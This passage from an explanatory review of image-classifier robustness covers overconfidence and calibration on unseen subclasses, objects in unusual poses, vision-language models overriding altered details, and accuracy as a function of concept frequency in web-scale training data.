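| ImageNet-25 | 25 | 383 | 3,872 | about 489,000 |
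| Living-17 | 17 | 34 | 34 | 39,780 |
| Non-living-26 | 26 | 52 | 52 | 60,108 |
| iNaturalist-25 | 25 | 3,427 | 3,427 | 171,000 |
| CIFAR-100 | 20 | 60 | 40 | 30,000 |

ImageNet-25 uses the 25 types that Hendrycks and Dietterich chose. iNaturalist-25 contains photographs of plants, animals and fungi grouped by biological order, so each unseen kind is a species. CIFAR-100, which has pictures of 32 by 32 pixels, served as a check.

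The researchers trained five architectures, from AlexNet (2012) through ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 to two newer designs, the vision transformer ViT-B/16 and ConvNeXt-T. They used only the two smaller networks, AlexNet and ResNet-18, on CIFAR-100, which makes 22 trained models in all. Every model started from random weights and learned only the broad labels. These are the results for ResNet-50, with ResNet-18 standing in on CIFAR-100:

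| Dataset | Accuracy, seen kinds | Accuracy, unseen kinds | Mean confidence, seen kinds | Mean confidence, unseen kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-25 | 91.0% | 60.7% | 93.4% | 82.3% |
| Living-17 | 89.2% | 56.8% | 93.4% | 84.4% |
| Non-living-26 | 84.0% | 45.3% | 88.1% | 71.8% |
| iNaturalist-25 | 76.2% | 63.6% | 86.6% | 82.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 84.7% | 44.8% | 90.9% | 78.5% |

On Living-17, the network's accuracy fell by 32.4 percentage points, while its mean confidence fell by only 9.0 points. The test set has 1,700 pictures of unseen kinds. If the network's mean confidence of 84.4% had matched its accuracy, it would have made about 265 errors on these pictures, but it made about 734.

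All 22 models showed the same pattern. Accuracy fell by 29 to 40 points on four of the datasets and by 7 to 13 on iNaturalist-25, while confidence fell by only 2 to 16. The newer designs did no better. ViT-B/16 had the largest mismatch between confidence and accuracy on Living-17 and ImageNet-25, and it was also less accurate than ResNet-50 on the kinds included in training, though transformers usually need more data than these training sets offer.

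### Expected calibration error

The expected calibration error, the gap between confidence and accuracy averaged over bins and weighted by their size, puts a number on this mismatch. Take 100 predictions in three bins:

| Bin | Predictions | Average confidence | Accuracy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High confidence | 60 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.20 |
| Medium | 30 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Low | 10 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.05 |

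The error is 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.3 × 0.25 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.20, or 20 points. Overall confidence (84%) exceeds overall accuracy (65%) by slightly less, 19 points, because accuracy exceeds confidence in the low bin.

On Living-17, ResNet-50's calibration error was 4.5 points for kinds seen in training and 27.6 points for unseen kinds. On the unseen kinds, its mean confidence was 84.4% and its accuracy was 56.8%. The difference equals the calibration error, so the network must have been overconfident at practically every confidence level, not only in its most confident predictions.

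The result can depend on where the bins begin and end, especially when most predictions fall in the top bin, as they did here. Su and colleagues therefore repeated the calculation with bins that each held the same number of predictions. The increase from seen to unseen kinds changed by at most 0.7 points for any model.

Confidence also became a worse guide to which individual answers were wrong. On the seen kinds of Living-17, a randomly chosen correct prediction had a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one 92.8% of the time. On unseen kinds, this fell to 74.8%, where 50% would be chance. This affects systems that answer only when their confidence is high and pass the rest to a person. Averaged over every share of the pictures that such a system might answer, its error rate rose from 1.4% on seen kinds to 24.8% on unseen kinds.

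### Damaged pictures as a comparison

Perhaps any loss of accuracy leaves a network this overconfident. To find out, Su and colleagues damaged the test pictures of seen kinds with 15 corruptions that Hendrycks and Dietterich had designed, including noise, blur, fog and heavy JPEG compression, each at five strengths. For each corruption, they estimated the strength at which ResNet-50 lost as much accuracy as it had lost on unseen kinds, and then compared the falls in confidence:

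| Dataset | Fall in confidence, damaged pictures | Fall in confidence, unseen kinds |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-25 | 18.6 points | 10.8 points |
| Living-17 | 19.0 | 8.9 |
| Non-living-26 | 23.1 | 16.2 |
| iNaturalist-25 | 8.3 | 3.8 |
| Average | 17.3 | 9.9 |

The network's confidence drops much more reliably for a bad picture than for an unfamiliar object. One plausible reason is that blur and noise destroy the detail the network uses to compute its features, so no label gets a very high score. A sharp photograph of a kind missing from the training data has plenty of detail, and some of it may match the wrong category well.

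Confidence was also too high on damaged pictures, but by less. On ImageNet-25, confidence fell by 18.6 points while accuracy fell by about 30. The iNaturalist row is weaker evidence than the others because only three of the 15 corruptions could be matched to such a small accuracy loss. Most of the other corruptions lowered accuracy by more, even at their mildest.

### What recalibration and novelty detectors repair

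The usual fix for overconfidence is temperature scaling, which divides every score by a constant *T* before the softmax. With *T* = 2, scores of 2, 1 and 0 for dog, fox and cat become 1, 0.5 and 0, and the confidence in "dog" drops from 0.67 to 0.51, but the chosen label stays the same. Su and colleagues picked *T* using held-out pictures of kinds seen in training, which are all a developer would normally have.

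On Living-17, this cut the calibration error on unseen kinds from 27.6 to 19.6 points. It worked best on iNaturalist-25 (19.3 to 8.3) and worst on ImageNet-25 (21.7 to 17.8). Vector scaling, which adjusts each label's score separately, lowered the error on Living-17 only to 25.3, possibly because it fitted the seen kinds too closely.

When the researchers chose a higher temperature *T* using labelled pictures of the unseen kinds, the error on those kinds fell further, to between 2 and 5 points, but the error on seen kinds rose to about 10. A developer would therefore need a way to detect unfamiliar kinds and apply the higher temperature only to them. Even then, a single temperature mostly rescales confidences and does little to give wrong answers lower confidence than right ones.

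Su and colleagues tried three standard scores for detecting unfamiliar kinds, and none worked well. They tested low confidence, the energy score, which uses the raw scores before the softmax, and the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a picture's internal features lie from the centre of the nearest known category. With a threshold that falsely flags 5% of seen kinds, low confidence would catch 12% to 16% of unseen kinds, but only 6% on iNaturalist-25. The energy score was about as weak, and the distance measure did slightly worse than chance. A network trained only on broad labels isn't trained to separate the kinds within a category, so the features of a new kind can fall among those of the kinds it has seen.

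Others had touched on calibration on unseen kinds before Su and colleagues called it unexplored. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) tested confidence scores on another BREEDS task, and *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) included Living-17 in a comparison of calibration methods on eight image tasks.

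Roschewitz and colleagues found that a simple addition to the recalibration pictures improved calibration on the shifted test sets of all eight tasks. They added about one unrelated photograph of a texture for every ten ordinary pictures and set its target to an equal probability for every label. On several tasks, however, calibration got worse on familiar data. With temperature scaling, that trade-off is unsurprising, because the texture pictures raise *T*, which applies to every image.

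Pretraining helped too. Su and colleagues took a network trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes, froze it and fitted a new last layer for ImageNet-25. Calibration error then rose by 12.8 points from seen to unseen kinds, compared with 19.2 without pretraining, and the distance measure now ranked an unseen kind as more novel than a seen one about 75% of the time. Accuracy still fell by 28 points, compared with 30 without pretraining.

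Roschewitz and colleagues likewise found better calibration in classifiers built on large pretrained models such as CLIP. Those models learned from huge datasets that may well contain gorillas and polar bears, so animals counted as "unseen" may not be new to them. Su and colleagues did not test vision-language models, and it is still unknown whether such models are equally overconfident about kinds that really are missing from their training data.

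### Does training on more kinds help?

Most of the datasets with large accuracy losses have few kinds per category. Living-17 and Non-living-26 have two, while iNaturalist-25, with much smaller losses, averages 137 species per order. This fits the idea that a network handles new kinds better when its training data covers the category better, but the datasets also differ in other ways.

Accuracy fell less on iNaturalist-25 than on ImageNet-25, mainly because the iNaturalist task is harder even on seen species. ResNet-50 scored 76.2% on seen species and 63.6% on unseen ones, compared with 91.0% and 60.7% on the seen and unseen kinds in ImageNet-25. The unseen species may also have close relatives in the training set. Santurkar and colleagues found that accuracy fell much further when they chose unseen kinds distantly related to the training kinds than when they chose close relatives. The number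 of training images is a less likely explanation for the smaller drop, since ImageNet-25 has almost three times as many and accuracy on it still fell 30 points.

Within ImageNet-25, the number of seen kinds varies widely between categories. Dogs have 117, and accuracy fell from 98.7% on seen kinds to 96.0% on unseen ones. Big cats have three, and accuracy fell from 96.0% to 5.3%, with a calibration error of 80.6 points. Across the 25 categories, those with more seen kinds tended to show less overconfidence on unseen ones (rank correlation −0.82).

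This comparison also has a confounder. ImageNet has a similar number of pictures for each kind, and many of the kinds are dogs, so dogs make up roughly 30% of the training images. A network trained on that mix would tend to predict "dog" when the evidence is unclear, raising its accuracy on unseen dogs and lowering it on unseen bears and big cats. Big cats are also easy to confuse with the separate category "cat".

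A controlled experiment gives firmer evidence. Su and colleagues kept the number of training images per category fixed and changed only how many kinds they came from:

| Kinds per category | Accuracy, seen kinds | Accuracy, unseen kinds | Increase in calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79.8% | 26.1% | 30.6 points |
| 2 | 85.2% | 35.9% | 28.9 |
| 3 | 85.6% | 44.4% | 23.8 |
| 4 | 85.8% | 45.8% | 22.6 |

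Increasing the number of kinds used in training from one to four, without adding pictures, raised accuracy on unseen kinds by almost 20 points, so variety matters separately from quantity. The gain from three kinds to four was small, but that step cannot have applied to all 25 categories, because five of them have fewer than four seen kinds. Each figure comes from a single training run.

Training on the missing kinds themselves helps more. Santurkar and colleagues retrained only the last layer of their ResNet-50 on pictures of the missing kinds. Accuracy on those kinds rose from 58.2% to 86.0% on Living-17 and from 41.8% to 76.6% on Non-living-26. As with Waterbirds, the network had already learned many of the features it needed, but its original last layer used them poorly. They trained the new layer only on the formerly missing kinds, though, so these scores do not show how well one layer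 would classify old and new kinds together.

### Atypical examples among ImageNet errors

If unfamiliar kinds cause so much trouble, they might be expected to account for many of the errors on ImageNet itself. In 2023, Peychev, Müller and colleagues, in *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet*, sorted the errors of 962 models with a program that looks for the mildest explanation first:

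1. The answer was acceptable, because two classes overlap or the picture shows several objects.
2. The model confused two very similar classes, such as a French horn and a cornet.
3. The picture shows something for which ImageNet has no label, and the model chose a close relative.
4. The object is an atypical example of its class, such as an oddly shaped whistle that a model labelled "perfume".
5. The model chose a class that often appears alongside the real one, such as "ski" for a ski mask in the mountains.
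6. None of these applies, which the researchers count as a severe failure.

Once acceptable answers were excluded, confusion between similar classes explained up to 88% of the errors on living things and up to 50% of those on man-made objects. In the best models, spurious correlations explained up to 15% of the errors on man-made objects. Atypical examples explained a few per cent at most and, unlike the other types of error, showed no strong link with a model's overall accuracy.

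The method probably undercounts errors on atypical pictures. Peychev and colleagues relied on a list of such pictures that experts had compiled from the mistakes of two very accurate models, so the list leaves out any atypical picture that both models classified correctly. The program also stops at the first explanation that fits an error, so it attributed only 12 of one model's 378 errors to atypical examples, while the experts had attributed 30.

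If the web searches used to build ImageNet missed a kind of whistle, the test pictures probably lack it too, in which case it cannot appear among the errors.

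## Familiar objects in unusual poses or with a changed detail

A training set can include every common kind of chair and still show nearly all of them upright. Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019), in *ObjectNet*, point out that ImageNet often shows objects on typical backgrounds, in few rotations and from few viewpoints. To build a test set without these regularities, they had workers photograph specified objects in their own homes, with rotation, background and viewpoint assigned at random. A worker might have had to photograph a chair lying on its side in the kitchen.

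ObjectNet has 50,000 images in 313 classes, 113 of which are also in ImageNet. On these shared classes, six networks from 2012 to 2018 performed 40–45% worse than on ImageNet. The shared classes are only slightly harder than the average ImageNet class, so the choice of classes explains little of the drop. Later networks scored higher on both sets, but the gap remained large. All six networks predate today's vision-language models, so their scores are weak evidence of how current systems would perform.

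The drop also has several possible causes. The instructions changed three things at once, and photographs taken in workers' homes may differ from web pictures in other ways, such as lighting. Barbu and colleagues forbid others to train on ObjectNet, but they tried it themselves and saw only small gains.

### Rendered objects in random poses

With computer graphics, researchers can change an object's pose and nothing else. In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) rendered 3D models of 30 objects found in traffic, such as a school bus and a traffic light, on a plain background. Inception-v3, a network trained on ImageNet, correctly labelled 83.23% of the images when the objects stood upright and turned in steps of 30 degrees. When rotation, position and distance were all random, it correctly labelled only 3.09% of the images of the median object.

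The 3.09% figure reflects the objects' distance as well as their rotation. Distances were random, so some objects appeared very small, and the network's correct answers clustered at close range. But Alcorn and colleagues also found that turning an object by only 8 to 10 degrees from a pose the network recognised could cause a misclassification.

The network's confidence tended to be lower when it was wrong, with a median of 0.21 for wrong answers and 0.41 for correct ones. But it still made confident errors throughout the range of poses. In wrong answers with a confidence of at least 0.7, it assigned the 30 objects to 797 different classes.

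Retraining on the difficult poses did not solve the problem. Alcorn and colleagues added misclassified images of the 30 objects to the ImageNet training data, but the retrained network did not generalise well to other objects of the same classes.

### Combinations of category and viewpoint

Madan, Henry and colleagues (2020) controlled which poses their networks saw in training, which nobody had done for Inception-v3. In *When and how CNNs generalize to out-of-distribution category-viewpoint combinations*, they arranged images in a grid with one row for each category and one column for each viewpoint, so each cell was a combination, such as a bus seen from the left. They then changed how many cells the training images came from while keeping the total number of images the same.

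Suppose there are four kinds of vehicle, four viewpoints and 1,200 training images. The cells marked "test" never appear in training:

| | Front | Left | Back | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bus | test | A | B | C |
| Car | C | test | A | B |
| Plane | B | C | test | A |
| Tank | A | B | C | test |

The A cells alone give four combinations of vehicle and viewpoint, with 300 training images each. Adding the B cells gives eight combinations with 150 images each, and adding the C cells as well gives twelve with 100 each. All three training sets have 300 images of every vehicle and 300 from every viewpoint, so they differ only in how many combinations they cover.

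A network trained on the smallest set could also identify the vehicle from the viewpoint alone, because every picture taken from the front shows a tank. It would then label a bus seen from the front "tank". Once the B cells are included, a front view may show a tank or a plane, and with the C cells it may also show a car. The viewpoint then predicts the vehicle less reliably, so training pushes the network more toward learning what each vehicle looks like.

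Madan and colleagues ran this experiment on four main datasets. iLab-2M contains photographs of toy vehicles on a turntable, in six categories and from six directions. Biased-Cars contains realistic computer-generated street scenes, with five car models seen from five ranges of angles. The other two contain handwritten digits, with the digit's position or size used in place of viewpoint. In each dataset, the test combinations include every category once and every viewpoint once.

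The networks started from random weights and had to identify both the category and the viewpoint. The main score is the geometric mean of the two accuracies, which is the square root of their product. A network with 90% accuracy on categories and 40% on viewpoints would score 60%.

Training on more combinations substantially raised scores on the unseen combinations in all four datasets. Scores on new images of the training combinations fell somewhat, because each category now looked more varied. An ordinary test set, which contains only the training combinations, would therefore have given higher scores to models trained on less varied data.

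More pictures of the same combinations would probably not have had this effect. Before the experiment, Madan and colleagues had enlarged each training set until performance on unseen combinations stopped improving, at 3,400 images for Biased-Cars and 70,000 for iLab-2M, but extra variety still helped beyond that point.

Performance on the unseen combinations improved even when the researchers started with the training combinations nearest in angle to the test ones and then added increasingly distant ones. This suggests that the improvement was not just due to larger sets being more likely to include close matches to the test views. Recognition of car models from entirely new viewpoints also improved, when the training images showed cars only from the front to the side and the test images showed them from the side to the back.

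Accuracy on categories alone, however, did not rise with every increase in variety, which Madan and colleagues attribute to the random choice of combinations. On UIUC 3D, performance on unseen combinations improved with variety but remained low because the dataset, with 5,400 photographs, is too small.

The number of pictures of each object is therefore only part of a dataset's coverage, though it matters for rare concepts in web data. Set A in the example has 300 images of every vehicle but lacks 12 of the 16 combinations.

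### Units that respond to a category from any viewpoint

To explain these results, Madan and colleagues looked at individual units in the last convolutional layer. A unit computes one of the layer's features and is highly active when that feature is present. It can help the network recognize a bus from a new angle if it responds to buses from every side, but not if it responds only to the left side.

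They measured this by averaging each unit's activity over the images in each cell of the grid and rescaling the averages to run from 0 to 1. The unit's preferred category is the row with the highest average. If $\hat{a}$ is the average activity for that category and $\bar{a}$ the average for all the others, the unit's selectivity is

$$S = \frac{\hat{a} - \bar{a}}{\hat{a} + \bar{a}}$$

Its invariance *I* is one minus the difference between its highest and lowest activity across the viewpoints of the preferred category. The specialisation score is $\sqrt{S \times I}$.

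For example, a unit might have activities of 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0 for buses from three viewpoints and an average of 0.1 for other vehicles. Its selectivity is (0.9 − 0.1)/(0.9 + 0.1) = 0.8, its invariance is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, and its specialisation is 0.8. Another unit might have an activity of 1 for buses from the left and 0 for everything else. Its selectivity is 1, but its invariance and specialisation are both 0.

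The median specialisation score and performance on unseen combinations both rose as the training set covered more combinations. This fits the explanation but does not show that specialised units produce the improvement. Showing that would require changing the units while keeping the training data the same.

The network's design also mattered. A single network that shared its layers between recognising category and recognising viewpoint did slightly better on familiar combinations than two separate networks, one for each task. On unseen combinations, the separate networks did much better, and their units were more specialised. Extra size does not explain this advantage, because the separate networks still did better on Biased-Cars with an eighth as many units. A plausible reason is that a shared network must preserve viewpoint information in the same features it uses to recognise the category.

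### People and models on unusual poses

Unusual poses could be hard for people as well as models. *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues, 2024) tested both on the same 147 rendered images of 51 kinds of object, with no background. Each image came with two labels to choose from, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. Each of the 24 people saw 49 of the images twice. The first time, half the people saw each image for 40 milliseconds and the other half for 150. A flickering pattern followed, meant to interrupt further processing. The second time, everyone could look for as long as they liked.

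| | Upright | Rotated |
|---|---|---|
| People, no time limit | 98.0% | 98.9% |
| People, 150 milliseconds | 98.0% | 88.4% |
| People, 40 milliseconds | 90.2% | 69.8% |
| Five image networks, average | 99.6% | 67.1% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 92.2% | 45.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1% | 62.5% |
| SigLIP | 98.0% | 84.0% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 84.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 98.0% | 96.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100% | 97.7% |

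With no time limit, people took two seconds on average and were as accurate on rotated objects as on upright ones. When they saw each picture for only 40 milliseconds, they did about as badly as the image networks. Ollikka and colleagues suggest that people need the extra time to gather more evidence, or for signals to travel back and forth between areas of the brain. The image networks process each picture in a single pass from the first layer to the last, so extra viewing time would not improve their accuracy.

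The researchers' choice of images puts the networks at a disadvantage. Another network, EfficientNet, had misclassified 45 of the 96 rotated images, and the researchers used its mistakes as the wrong labels for those images. The five networks averaged 80.0% on the 51 rotated images that EfficientNet had classified correctly, compared with 54.2% on the 45 it had misclassified. People scored nearly 100% on the easier images too, so the selection explains only part of the gap between people and networks.

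EfficientNet misclassified only 14.5% of random poses in earlier work, compared with the 97% that Alcorn and colleagues report for Inception-v3. The two figures are not directly comparable, since they also varied distance and position in the Inception-v3 test. EfficientNet had also trained on a much larger collection, of about 300 million images, before training on ImageNet.

At 40 milliseconds, people and the networks were similarly accurate but tended to make different mistakes. Two observers who are each right 70% of the time would both be right or both be wrong on 58% of images by chance alone (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). After correcting for chance agreement, Ollikka and colleagues found that the networks' errors resembled one another's much more than they resembled people's. All the networks labelled a rotated stretcher "matchstick", perhaps because its legs look like matches. People usually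 got the stretcher right, but at 40 milliseconds many mistook a jellyfish for a lampshade. These mistakes suggest people relied more on overall structure and the networks more on details, though the researchers did not vary structure and texture separately.

The two Gemini models almost matched people who had no time limit, so it was already wrong in 2024 to say that models in general fail on rotated objects. It is unclear why Gemini did so much better than Claude and GPT-4o. It may have been trained on different data or made better use of the two labels when interpreting the image.

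### Well-known things with a changed detail

Photographs also almost never show a dog with five legs. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) tested whether models would detect such a change or give the answer that is usually correct.

In one study, researchers used an image generator to draw well-known animals with one extra leg each. People reviewed the results and kept 91 animals, 23 birds with three legs and 68 mammals with five. The researchers then asked a neutral question, "How many legs does this animal have?" Other tasks used logos with an extra stripe or circle, flags with a star or stripe added or removed, chessboards with one piece missing or replaced, and game boards with an extra or missing row or column. Another used optical illusions redrawn to reverse the correct answer, and a final task used grids of dots or tally marks in which one cell broke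 the pattern.

The five models were Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. On 66 unaltered images, all of them answered every question correctly. On the test images, their average results were:

| Task | Correct answers | Answers matching what is usual |
|---|---|---|
| Animal legs | 2.12% | 94.14% |
| Logos | 6.13% | 92.99% |
| Flags | 9.25% | 88.92% |
| Chess pieces | 26.25% | 67.92% |
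| Game boards | 2.26% | 93.45% |
| Optical illusions | 50.87% | 49.05% |
| Patterned grids | 22.44% | 43.45% |
| Average of tasks | 17.05% | 75.70% |

The illusions raise the average because they have yes-or-no answers and half the images are the familiar versions. Without them, the average would be about 11.4%.

Prompting the models to look more carefully barely helped. Telling them to ignore prior knowledge and use only what is visible raised average accuracy from 17.05% to 18.92%, and asking them to double-check their answers raised it to 19.75%. For animals, asking the models to locate each leg before counting raised accuracy only from 2.12% to 2.80%. Even with the original and altered animals side by side, the models reported a difference in the number of legs in only 11.76% of cases.

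People can see the extra legs. In a separate test, 78 participants were 50% accurate on the altered animals after a fifth of a second and 93.75% accurate after two seconds. They gave the usual number 34.44% of the time at the shortest viewing time and 5% of the time at two seconds. The comparison with the models slightly favours people, because they chose from a list of answers while the models had to supply a number.

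### Prior knowledge or poor counting

Poor counting alone probably doesn't explain these errors. A model that often miscounts by one would call some five-legged dogs four-legged, but it should also sometimes answer "six", and for animals the models gave the usual number 94.14% of the time. Their perfect scores on unaltered images don't rule out poor counting, because a model can say that an ordinary dog has four legs without counting them.

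Better evidence comes from changes to the prompt or picture that don't change the counting task. Writing the subject's name above the picture, such as "Adidas" above a logo, lowered average accuracy from 17.05% to 12.56%. Putting the name in the question had a similar effect, cutting o4-mini's accuracy on chess pieces from 44.10% to 15.62%. Poor counting cannot easily explain these drops, but naming the subject could well strengthen its association with the usual number.

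Removing or changing the background raised average accuracy to 38.14% and roughly halved the share of usual answers, to 35.12%. This is also consistent with prior knowledge affecting the answers, though counting may also be easier in a simpler picture.

Vo and colleagues then examined a small open model, LLaVA-OneVision. They trained a simple classifier on the features from its image network to tell four-legged mammals from five-legged ones, and it was right 95.26% of the time. The complete model was right 49.71% of the time, no better than guessing, and answered "4" for 99.43% of the five-legged animals. They conclude that the image network detects the extra leg and the language model overrides it. However, the classifier was trained on thousands of examples of generated animals, so it could have learned to recognise traces left by the editing program rather than the extra leg.

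The same experiment also shows a weakness in counting. The complete model scored only 65.52% when asked to tell four plain rectangles from five, a task with no familiar answer. Memorisation also cannot explain the 22.44% accuracy on the patterned grids, because Vo and colleagues invented the patterns. About half of the wrong answers there matched the surrounding cells, which is a bias towards the rest of the picture rather than towards outside knowledge. Some errors on game boards would be unsurprising even without any bias, since counting the lines on a Go board with an extra row means getting to 20.

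Hints can make a model give the usual answer less often without making it much more accurate. The researchers showed o4-mini one normal and one altered animal with the correct labels, then warned it that the next animal had an unusual number of legs. Its share of usual answers fell from 97.25% to 13.04%, but its accuracy rose only from 0.18% to 8.30%, as most of its answers were now other wrong numbers. With the same help, GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 9.52% to 60.81%.

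Training a model to point at objects made a large difference. Moondream-2B, a small model whose counting function lists the coordinates of each object it finds, scored 74.36% on animal legs. Molmo-72B scored 48.90% overall and 90.11% when it pointed. Both models did much worse on logos and patterned grids, so pointing does not fix counting in general. Together, the results suggest that prior knowledge causes many of the errors, especially for animals and logos, but many models would still count poorly without it.

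Larger models were no more reliable. The 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL was slightly less accurate than the 7-billion version and gave the usual answer more often (67.94% against 52.56%). A larger model may have learned more about what things normally look like, which helps with ordinary pictures but hurts with altered ones.

The newest models that Vo and colleagues tested were GPT-5 and Grok 4, both from 2025. Grok 4 averaged 17.71%, about the same as the older models, while GPT-5 averaged 30.72%. GPT-5 scored 84.72% on chess pieces but only 4.76% on animal legs. A test on ordinary animals could not show whether newer models do better, because even the older models had perfect scores there.

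## Rare concepts in web-scale training data

Many real things are scarce in the web images from which vision-language models learn. CLIP gets 60% to 80% of ImageNet pictures right overall, but *The Neglected Tails in Vision-Language Models* (Parashar, Lin et al., 2024) reports that its accuracy is below 10% on more than ten ImageNet classes, including the night snake. ImageNet has a similar number of pictures for each class, whereas a web collection contains whatever people post, so nobody knows how many night snakes it includes until someone counts them.

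### Counting concepts in captions and pictures

In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) made the broadest early count of how often concepts appear in web-scale training data. They counted 4,029 concepts in five training sets of captioned images: CC-3M, CC-12M, YFCC-15M, LAION-400M and LAION-Aesthetics. The numbers in the names give the approximate size in millions of image-caption pairs. Most of the concepts are class names, such as "tench", or nouns from test captions. They came from 27 test sets, of which 17 were for classification, eight for image generation and two for retrieval (finding the picture that fits a caption, or the reverse).

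The count had three steps:

1. A program indexed every caption by its words, reduced to their dictionary forms. For a name of several words, it looked for captions that contain all of them.
2. RAM++, a network that tags images, checked every picture for the concepts, using a short description of each. A concept counted as present if RAM++ gave it a probability of at least 0.7.
3. The final frequency was the number of pairs in which both the caption and the picture contained the concept.

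The researchers chose the high threshold to avoid false matches, but it also missed some real ones. A count of zero therefore doesn't prove that a concept is absent.

Counting concepts only in captions or only in pictures would miss mismatches between the two. A photograph of a newt captioned "our weekend" doesn't help CLIP connect the animal with the word "newt". In 5.3% of the pairs in LAION-400M, the caption and picture had no concept in common. The share was about 17% in CC-3M and CC-12M, and 36.5% in YFCC-15M, whose captions come from Flickr users and often give the context of a picture rather than describe it. When the researchers checked 200 random pairs from each set by hand, they found similar shares, from 7% in LAION-400M to 40.5% in YFCC-15M.

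In every training set studied, a few concepts were very common and more than two-thirds were extremely rare relative to the size of the set, a pattern called a long tail. Concepts that were rare in one set also tended to be rare in the others, with correlations of 0.63 to 0.97 between the frequencies in different sets. Collecting another large set of data from the web would therefore probably leave much the same gaps.

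### Accuracy and the logarithm of frequency

Udandarao and colleagues compared these frequencies with the performance of 10 CLIP models and 24 image generators. For the CLIP models, zero-shot accuracy rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of frequency:

$$\text{accuracy} = a + b\,\log_{10}(\text{frequency})$$

Here *a* is the accuracy for a concept with one picture, and the slope *b* is the number of percentage points gained with each tenfold increase in pictures.

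In an invented example where *a* is 20 and *b* is 10, a concept with 100 pictures would have an accuracy of 40%, and one with 1,000 pictures would have 50%. Reaching 70% would take 100,000 pictures, a thousand times as many as the first concept has.

If the relation is causal, adding pictures raises accuracy much more for rare concepts than for common ones. With the same invented numbers, 1,000 more pictures would raise accuracy by 10.4 points for a concept that had 100, but by 0.04 points for one that had 100,000.

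The measured averages for five of the ten CLIP models are:

| Training set and network | No matched pairs | 1–10 | 10–100 | 100–1,000 | 1,000–10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC-3M, ResNet-50 | 5.1% | 13.9% | 20.2% | 32.9% | 44.3% |
| CC-12M, ViT-B/16 | 16.5% | 25.6% | 32.1% | 45.7% | 57.1% |
| YFCC-15M, ViT-B/16 | 20.8% | 25.1% | 29.7% | 38.7% | 46.0% |
| LAION-400M, ViT-B/32 | 47.4% | 46.4% | 50.5% | 56.0% | 65.0% |
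| LAION-400M, ViT-L/14 | 60.4% | 58.9% | 62.4% | 67.6% | 76.7% |

Frequency grows about a thousandfold, or three tenfold steps, between the 1–10 column and the last one. The ten models gained an average of 5.9 to 10.5 points of accuracy per step. The LAION-400M models gained about 6, and at that rate a 10-point improvement would take 40 to 50 times as many pictures. This is only an approximation because the gain varies between steps. ViT-B/32, for example, gained about 4, 5 and 9 points.

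ViT-L/14, the larger of the two LAION-400M networks in the table, was 12 to 13 points more accurate than ViT-B/32 at every frequency. The extra size raised *a* but barely changed *b*.

How often a concept appears in the training data doesn't determine accuracy by itself. Accuracy on concepts with 1 to 10 matched pairs was 13.9% for the CC-3M model and 46.4% for the smaller LAION-400M model. Part of the difference may come from related pictures, because a model trained on pictures of many kinds of finch has already learned much of what it needs to recognise a rare one.

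Models trained on smaller sets did clearly worse on concepts with no matched pairs than on the rest. Models trained on LAION-400M did about as well on these concepts as on those with 1 to 10 pairs. Many of the concepts probably do occur in LAION-400M but were missed in the count. Udandarao and colleagues left concepts with no matched pairs out of their main analysis, but the trend remained when they included them.

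Accuracy also sometimes dipped for the most frequent concepts. Many of these are words that apply to very different pictures because they are ambiguous, like "watch" and "fly", or broad, like "dog".

Retrieval and most automatic scores for the image generators followed the same logarithmic pattern. Existing human ratings of generated images were less consistent, so the researchers ran their own small test with portraits of 360 public figures. Six volunteers judged whether each portrait showed the right person, and the portraits were more accurate for people whose names appeared more often in the captions.

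### Near-copies and synthetic data

A common concept has more training pictures, so it is more likely to have some that are near-copies of the test pictures. To check whether this explained why models are more accurate on common concepts, Udandarao and colleagues took a version of LAION with 200 million image-text pairs and removed the 50 million whose pictures were most similar to the test pictures. A CLIP model trained on the remaining 150 million pairs was much less accurate overall, but its accuracy on a concept still rose with the logarithm of the concept's frequency.

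The control is incomplete because the researchers measured similarity only against ImageNet's validation images, although they evaluated the model on 17 classification sets and two retrieval sets. Near-copies of pictures in the other sets may have remained.

Another control used models trained on SynthCI-30M, a set of 30 million artificial images and captions with a deliberately different mix of concepts. These models showed the same trend, so it doesn't depend on which concepts are common on the web.

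Neither control changes one concept's frequency while holding everything else fixed. Rare concepts may also be harder to recognise for other reasons, for example because many are species that look alike.

### "Let It Wag!"

Udandarao and colleagues built a test set called "Let It Wag!" from 290 of the rarest concepts, including eggnog, the wormsnake and the tropical kingbird. They downloaded about 130,000 pictures from three online sources, spread them evenly over the concepts and checked the labels by hand. To limit overlap with training data, they searched only for pictures from after January 2023.

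All 40 models tested did worse on the "Let It Wag!" test set than on ImageNet, by 11.5 to 36.8 percentage points. OpenAI's largest CLIP model in the test, for example, scored 75.54% on ImageNet and 45.31% on "Let It Wag!". The researchers describe the drop as up to 20 points, but their full results show a larger drop for 26 of the 40 models.

The gap tended to narrow among the larger models, where each additional point on ImageNet came with about 1.6 points on "Let It Wag!". Some narrowing is expected as ImageNet scores approach their ceiling, which is below 100% because some of the labels are wrong.

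Rarity can't account for the whole accuracy gap between ImageNet and the rare concepts, because the two sets aren't matched for difficulty. ImageNet has some hard classes, but the rare concepts include many bird species and aircraft variants, such as the A310 and the DHC-8-300, that most people couldn't tell apart.

### Why CLIP copes better than an ordinary classifier

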